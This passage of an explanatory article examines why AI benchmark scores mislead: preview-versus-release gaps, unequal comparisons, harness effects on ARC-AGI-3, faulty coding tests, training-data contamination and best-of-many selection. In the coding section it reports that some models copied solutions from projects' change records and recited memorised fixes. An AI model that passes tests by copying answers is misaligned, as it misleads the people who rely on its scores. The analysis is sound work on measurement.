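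ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the same kind of puzzles in April 2025. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it often failed to return an answer at first, but it scored about 61% in a later run. The released model's best score was therefore about 15 points below the cheaper preview result and 27 below the other.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and product use, and that every available setting used less computation than the preview had. OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the public ARC-AGI-1 practice set, but said it had not trained the released model on any ARC-AGI data. Training on the practice puzzles was within the rules, since that is their purpose, but it gave the preview an advantage over the released model.

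The same independent organisation ran both ARC-AGI-1 tests, so the large drop in score can't be due to a developer's generous marking or an outsider's poor test harness. This makes it more likely that differences in the model and its compute budget also caused much of the FrontierMath gap. It also means that an independent test of a preview is weak evidence of how the released product will perform, unless the developer discloses what it changed.

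The ability that the preview demonstrated did reach the public about a year later. In December 2025 ARC Prize measured 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro, a released model, at under $12 per puzzle. It estimated that the preview's best result had cost around $4,500 per puzzle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the company's next generation of models, reports 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. (The newer ARC-AGI-3 has had a separate dispute, over the harness.)

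### Comparisons on unequal terms

Some headline claims fail without any new test because the developer measured its own model and its rivals differently. For example, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o reported an MMLU score of 88.7%, but GPT-4o had reasoned step by step while the other models in the chart had not. Measured the same way as those models, it scored 87.2%.

The 1.5-point difference made up most of GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8%. Without it, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4, about what chance alone could produce on a test of this length. Chan credits OpenAI for mentioning the step-by-step reasoning in its caption, but objects that the company didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it. He also points out that the post covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wonders whether GPT-4o did worse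 on the other four.

Whether Gemini Ultra or GPT-4 scored higher on MMLU depended on the method used. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on the test, with 90.0% against their 89.8%. That score came from taking the majority answer over 32 attempts at each question. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the same method, but with ordinary prompting it led Gemini Ultra by 86.4% to 83.7%. Google's technical report included all four of the models' scores, but its publicity compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with the 86.4% that GPT-4 scored with ordinary prompting.

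### How voting raises a score

Taking the most common of many answers works because a model's correct answers match, while its mistakes often differ. In a competition such as the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model's wrong guesses tend to be spread across many numbers.

Imagine a test of ten questions on which a model tries each question either once or 64 times. The questions fall into three groups:

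| Questions | Chance that one attempt is right | Wrong answers | Expected points, one attempt | Expected points, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy | 90% | scattered | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 medium | 40% | scattered | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 hard | 10% | same mistake 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| All 10 | | | 5.9 | 8.0 |

A single attempt has an expected score of 59%, while voting across 64 attempts scores 80%. Most of the rise comes from the medium questions, where only about 26 of the 64 answers are correct but no single wrong answer gets nearly as many votes. On the hard questions, voting lowers the score slightly because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, which then gets the most votes.

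Under the pass@k rule, where one correct attempt is enough, the same 64 answers would score almost 100%, but picking out the correct one requires already knowing the answer. Voting works without that knowledge, so it is a legitimate way to use a model, and customers could do it too. They would have to pay for 64 answers instead of one, though, and a comparison is fair only if the rival model also gets 64 votes.

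xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 broke this last condition. The company reported 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, which is 28 of the 30 questions, using a vote over 64 answers. Its chart showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, but o3-mini's bar was for one attempt. OpenAI employees soon pointed out the omission. On one attempt each, Grok 3 scored below o3-mini, and xAI had published the figures needed to see this. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts in the past. The evidence supports the claim that Grok 3 could reach 93% at 64 times the usual cost. It doesn't support the claim that Grok 3 was better than o3-mini, since the chart had no result for o3-mini under the same rule.

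### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known early case involved an unsuitable comparison with people. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". It scored 298 out of 400.

Martínez (2024) looked into the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. A score of 298 is near the 90th percentile among people who sit the exam in February in Illinois. Many February candidates are repeating the exam after failing it in July, and they score well below the general population of test takers. Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

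| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

He also reran the multiple-choice part and got the same score as the original test. He questioned the essay part of the raw score because the graders had not followed the official marking procedure. Most of the fall from the 90th percentile to the 62nd therefore happened without any change in GPT-4's score. The estimates for first-time candidates and for those who passed are less certain than the basic criticism of the February group, because the examiners don't publish the full distribution and the estimates rely on statistical assumptions.

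The bar exam is now an easy test for an AI system, but the mistake is still easy to repeat, because "better than 90% of people" depends on which people the developer chose to compare it with.

### FrontierMath in 2026

Released models have since passed the 25% that OpenAI announced for o3. In Epoch AI's tests on Tiers 1–3, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, scored 38%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in 2026. Epoch AI used a larger token budget for these tests, so the scores are not strictly comparable with o3's 10%, but the larger budget is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise. OpenAI also gave Epoch AI access to GPT-5.4 before its release. Epoch AI's figure for o3 had come out four months after OpenAI's.

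Attention has since moved to Tier 4, which began as 50 problems that each took a professor or postdoctoral researcher weeks of work. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, no model scored more than about 5%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, rounded to 98% in its announcement.

FrontierMath changed before Astra was tested on it. According to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), OpenAI found more errors in the test than it had expected. Epoch AI then used two language models to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians review them one by one. In June 2026, this led to a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 deleted problems in Tier 4, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. Scores from the two versions shouldn't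 be compared directly, because even a good model can lose points on a faulty problem. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI discovered that its marking program had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41. Epoch AI probably ran the test or took part in it, because OpenAI could see only 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the first version and, unless its access has grown, could not have produced a score on all 41 by itself. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for the score. Epoch AI had withheld 20 problems from OpenAI, and at least 13 of them must have remained after the deletion of 7 problems. With only one wrong answer overall, Astra must have solved at least 12 of those.

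Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it is now so easy that it no longer separates the best models. As henry explains, the declaration counts all attempts by all models together. Each problem has now been solved at least once by some system, and Astra solved the last one. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI also gives Astra the highest score it has recorded across several mathematics benchmarks combined.

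The large gap on FrontierMath has closed. OpenAI's scores may still be a few percentage points too high, because its table reports each model's maximum score at any level of reasoning effort, which favours lucky runs. With five effort levels, a model that has a 95% chance of solving each of 41 problems would get a reported score of about 98.5% on average. The figures for rivals are uncertain by a similar amount. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%, while henry gives it 90.2%, a difference of one problem. GPT-5 Pro's results also varied between runs on the first version of Tier 4. It solved six problems in each of two runs, but not exactly the same six, and eight in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

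First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tested Astra on ten research problems that call for a written proof. The tests ran over four days in October 2026. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) reports that Astra solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a harness that an academic team built on Astra, solved nine. The direct test of Astra cost $36, and the ProofCouncil run cost $1,888.

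Seven out of ten is well below 97.6%, but it doesn't contradict the Tier 4 score. Writing a full proof is a different task from finding a number, and with only ten problems the standard error is about 14 points. The result does confirm that Astra can do difficult mathematics on questions that OpenAI could not have seen. Its success rate is far lower on problems that mathematicians have not solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Astra settled 2 of 68 with a budget of $300 per problem, and that four other models settled none.

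## Who is right when the outsider's setup gives the lower score?

In the o3 cases, outsiders' scores were lower than the preview's and better reflected the product, but sometimes the outsider's lower score is the misleading one. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to the puzzles ARC Prize had used to test o3. ARC Prize eventually ran one model in two harnesses and published both sets of results.

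### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, which object they move or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for such games, lists 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test models, and 55 private games for a competition. The semi-private games are secret, and a developer whose model ARC Prize tests must agree not to keep copies.

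The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public try the games, and the baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed it. If the baseline is h moves and the model needs a moves,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

The test's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the example of a level that takes people 10 moves and a model 100, for which the model scores 1%. A model that needs twice as many moves as people scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves count, so a model loses no points for thinking longer.

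A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as a typical person who finished each level. Many people did worse or didn't finish. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### How the harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize deliberately keeps its official harness plain to measure the model's ability rather than the ingenuity of the people who built software for it. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game in a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

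All the leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to see where the two models went wrong. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored a record 7.8% on the semi-private games, but commentators treated the score as a sign of how much the model still lacked. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it a "scandalous figure".

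OpenAI was puzzled, because Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and had beaten a strategy game that came out after its training data ended. ARC Prize's analysis prompted OpenAI's staff to look at Sol's own attempts. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), they blamed two features of the harness. One was that the model lost its reasoning after every move:

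1. The harness sends the model the current grid, along with a record of past moves and the model's brief notes on them.
2. The model reasons in private before it replies. It might conclude, for example, that a red block is a key and that it needs to push the block to the far wall in six moves.
3. The model replies with the first of those moves, and the harness carries it out in the game.
4. The harness sends the next request without the private reasoning. The model can see that it moved left, but it can't see the plan behind the move, so it has to work out the game again.

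The model also lost its older moves, because the harness deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record held at most about 42 grids. By the end of a hundred-move game, the model would have lost more than half of its history, including the early moves in which it learned what the controls did.

OpenAI reran the games through its Responses API, the newer of its two programming interfaces for outside software. It turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products. With "retained reasoning", the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation from one move to the next. With "compaction", the software summarises the conversation when it gets too long, and the model continues from the summary. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.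 Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

OpenAI's high scores for o3 had come with far more computation than users would get, but extra computation can't explain the rise here, since the model produced less output when it scored higher. Memorised games can't explain it either, since the same model played the same games both times. But OpenAI had an interest in the result, ran the test itself and reported only the combined effect of the two settings.

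The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had recently scored. The two scores aren't comparable because they come from different games and different harnesses. In the official harness, Sol had done much better on the public games than on the semi-private ones. If the two settings raised its semi-private score in the same proportion as its public score, it would get about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score. This is only a rough guess, because ARC Prize's results page still gives 7.78% for Sol and no figure with the two settings on.

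ARC Prize largely accepted the criticism. Its co-founder François Chollet said that harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of it are off limits, but that general settings available to any customer are acceptable. He saw "a potential parity issue" in giving different developers' models different settings, but thought it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

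### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in two ways. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation, which for Astra are the same two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a cost for each level of reasoning effort:

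| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
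| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

News reports usually quoted 62.7% and 99.9%, the best score in each harness, but the two scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Across effort levels, its scores varied by about 3 points with the adapter and by 45 points in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every level. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

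Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may have played a part. It's also possible that a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that thinking in private and then lose it.

These runs are the best evidence that OpenAI's diagnosis in July was correct, because ARC Prize did the testing on games OpenAI could not have practised on, and the same two settings again made a very large difference. Each of the twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows, so the foundation apparently made an exception.

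With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human efficiency by the test's measure. People are still much cheaper. The best adapter run cost about $340 per game, assuming the run covered all 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

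Even 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average human tester, although that estimate may not apply exactly to the semi-private games. So Astra can probably play unfamiliar games better than most people with either harness.

### Why 99.9% against 7.8% is the wrong comparison

OpenAI put 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in one row of its launch table. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 came from ARC Prize's Standard harness. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, but many reports left out the lower one. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

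The difference between those two figures is 92.1 points, and ARC Prize's table makes it possible to divide it up:

- 54.9 points come from the change of model, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, both at maximum effort in the Standard harness.
- 35.9 points come from the change of harness, from 62.7% to 98.6%, still at maximum effort.
- 1.3 points come from choosing the effort level with the best result, from 98.6% to 99.9%.

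The share of the gain attributed to the harness depends on whether the harness or the model is changed first. If ARC Prize had put Sol in the adapter first, that share would be different, but nobody has published that result. Of the available comparisons between Sol and Astra, only 62.7% against 7.8% uses the same harness for both models. That eightfold rise in two months is still a remarkable improvement, and OpenAI could have made its case with it.

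Broader tests showed a smaller improvement. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and Sol scored 60.9. Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, which also combines many benchmarks, and Sol scored 162. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

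### The figures that moved after launch

OpenAI's launch figures were not stable either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed results on five tests after first publishing it on 3 September. The last column includes the figures in a later copy of the post:

| Test | Model | First version | Later versions |
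|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83%, then 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% |
| ExploitBench, recent software flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5%, then 5.5% |
| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
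| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are normal because the setup is often still shifting in the days before a launch. He would like companies to state what they changed. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They said companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing.

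The changes in the table favoured Astra less consistently than TNW thought. Claude's health scores went up, Sol's ExploitBench score rose and narrowed Astra's lead, and OpenAI reversed the two changes that had helped Astra most. Carelessness explains this at least as well as a plan to inflate the results. Not all the changes were small. Fable 5.1's score on a 41-problem test fell from 87.8% to 78%, which is four fewer correct answers, and OpenAI has not explained why. The change in the hallucination rate can't be assessed because, as Reuel and Hardy point out, the system card doesn't give the number of questions.

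A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort. The published post gave 99.9%, the result at high effort. OpenAI had probably just switched to the best of the six runs, as it did for the other tests in its launch table.

The ExploitBench figure is more relevant to the dispute over harnesses. This version of the test measures whether a model can exploit recently discovered software flaws within 300 turns. In a footnote, OpenAI describes Sol's 5.5% as an artefact of that limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI had objected in July when a restrictive setup gave Sol a low score on ARC-AGI-3. Here it put Sol's restricted score in its own table and the higher one in the footnote, which made Astra's 39% look more impressive.

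### The case for each harness

The best argument for ARC Prize's Standard harness is that without a common setup, scores depend heavily on how much engineering went into each harness. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% for the same model on the same games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They also reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the total somewhat. A developer that could choose any harness for its own model could beat almost any rival that ARC Prize had tested in a plain harness.

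ARC Prize can also reply that the Standard harness lets a model keep notes. A person who knew they would forget their reasoning after every move would write down their plan, so a model that doesn't has a real weakness. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Also, ARC Prize can read the notes but not the private reasoning that the adapter preserves.

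OpenAI's best argument is that the Standard harness tests its models under conditions they were not built for. OpenAI trains them to keep their reasoning through a long task and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The two settings contain no knowledge of the games, and any customer can turn them on. The adapter is also the fairer test by ARC Prize's stated principle. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for people and AI systems, and human testers remembered what they were thinking from one move to the next.

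However, customers get the benefit only if they use the right settings. In a July post, OpenAI urges developers to move from its older interface to the Responses API, so presumably some had not. A business whose software discards the model's reasoning might get performance closer to the Standard result without knowing why.

The same setup can also affect some models more than others. After the July dispute, The Decoder reported disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. The results ARC Prize released in December 2026 show how much the effect varies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores in both harnesses for two newer models, and the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness but seems to list adapter scores for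 these models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads by 11 points in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2 with the adapter. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. The Standard scores still separate them, but they partly measure how well a model performs without its private reasoning. That is useful to know, but it is probably not what most readers think a reasoning score means.

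Both of Astra's September scores were accurate. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models in the same plain software, and 98.6% is the right one for judging how well Astra can play these games through the interface OpenAI recommends (or 99.9% if the user is free to choose the effort level). As an estimate of the model's ability, 62.7% was much too low, even though a competent, independent organisation had produced it with a published method. ARC Prize now reports both results for its tests and labels each with its harness.

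An independent check can therefore understate what a system can do, and this matters most when someone cites a low score as evidence that the system is safe. OpenAI says it had seen the same fault before, when other testers' generic harnesses dropped its models' reasoning and produced surprisingly low scores. Outsiders may struggle to find such faults without help from the developer, which knows how it trained the model and can read reasoning that it hides from everyone else. Developers also have little reason to look for mistakes that make their scores too high, so the known examples of faulty outside tests probably overrepresent those that made a model look worse than it was.

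## Can a score be reproduced and still mislead?

Sometimes an outsider's score agrees with the developer's and both are misleading. If the marking is faulty, the answers were in the training data, or the developer picked and tuned the model to suit the test, an outsider's re-run will give much the same score. Readers then have no discrepancy to alert them, unlike in the disputes over o3 and ARC-AGI-3, where the two scores differed.

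### Faulty tasks in two coding tests

Until early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding ability in launch announcements. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes its own fix. A program then runs hidden tests to check that the bug is gone and that nothing else broke. The fix counts only if it passes all the tests.

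The projects' own programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and a different fix can fail them even if it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the problem. OpenAI took 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

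- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One set of tests calls a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions. A model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One original fix dealt with three bugs at once, and the tests check for all three, but the model is told about only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

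The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, though it is often quoted as if it described the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions, but some may also accept wrong ones. The flawed share of the benchmark is therefore at least 16%. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the benchmark may have caused most of the remaining failures.

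OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Five months later it audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each of the 286 in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the same tasks separately and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

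Some of these faults lower a model's score. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions call for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows them fails. Other faults raise the score because the tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this weakness in the tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

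The faults don't simply cancel out. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers counted 24.7% of the tasks as broken in some way other than having lenient tests. If all of those were impossible, no model could score above 75.3%. So the leading models were passing some tasks whose requirements they had not been told, either by guessing well or by already knowing the answer.

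Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, a month before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. After it switched to a newer test, DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, so OpenAI had some reason to want the test discredited. But Artificial Analysis had already rejected it on other grounds, and an earlier OpenAI audit had found fault with a benchmark that OpenAI itself had created.

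### Answers in the training data

A model that works from the bug report alone is more likely to fail a narrow test than one that has memorised the original fix. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called edit_only, which the report doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a memorised detail, that the setting was added in about version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6 points on the benchmark, though the model may have solved some of them by guessing sensibly.

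OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite the original fix or exact details of the report for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the conversations for leaks. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the answers. It doesn't include how many tasks each could recite, so it is little help in estimating how much this raised their scores.

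In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gain. They counted a task as contaminated if the project was in a model's training data and the original fix was still part of the project's code when the training data ended. Without the contaminated tasks, the ten best systems' scores on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value. The effect shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute this to newer models being better at solving problems they haven't seen. The filter may exaggerate the effect, because many of the tasks it keeps involve code that programmers later rewrote, which may be harder to fix for other reasons.

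A controlled experiment avoids that difficulty. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 15,000 clean examples and another on a slightly smaller set that included six entire benchmarks three times each. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second 53.3%, so including the benchmarks in training added about 11 points. A copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples improved more, reaching 61.2%.

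The most blatant case so far is from November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) ordinary benchmark questions and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the test's next questions, in order and with their answers, although none of this was in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the official solutions and a misspelling of "example".

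The team then recalculated the scores with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four. This adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, so not every developer has let leakage happen on ERNIE's scale.

Keeping the questions secret would prevent most of this, but it would also rule out outside audits like those of the two coding tests. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The questions stay private, but the tester publishes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

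### A special version of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)),

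so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's value for money with a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (launch message quoted in Willison, 2025). That rating put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public version found that it was less expressive and used far fewer emoji.

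LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes. These showed that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also put the public version through the same voting, and AI News reported that this version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

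In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores, according to Neowin. The score of 1417 probably reflected fairly how much voters liked the experimental version, and another round of voting would probably have confirmed it, but it did not measure the model people could download. The o3 preview had caused the same confusion a few months earlier, but OpenAI had at least not yet released o3 when it announced the preview's scores.

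### Picking the best of many variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. They examined records of about 2 million votes and sampled live comparisons to identify who had made the anonymous entries. LMArena let certain companies test privately and publish only the result they preferred, but no academic laboratory was doing this.

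Like publishing the best of several runs, publishing the best of several variants inflates a score, even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten of them, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. One variant has a 93.3% chance of coming out less than 3 points (1.5 standard errors) above its true level. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So half the time, the winner looks more than 3 points better than it is. The average exaggeration is 1.54 standard errors, or 3.1 points, and it grows slowly with the number of variants:

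| Variants tested | Average exaggeration (standard errors) | With a 2-point standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |

Whether a re-run would expose this depends on where the error comes from. If it comes from random variation between runs, the outsider's score will be about 3 points lower on average, but that score has a 2-point error of its own, so the outsider can hardly tell the drop from chance. The error may instead come from the choice of questions, if the test happened to include more that the winner could answer than its rivals could. The winner will answer them correctly again in the re-run, so the outsider will confirm the inflated score, and only new questions would lower it.

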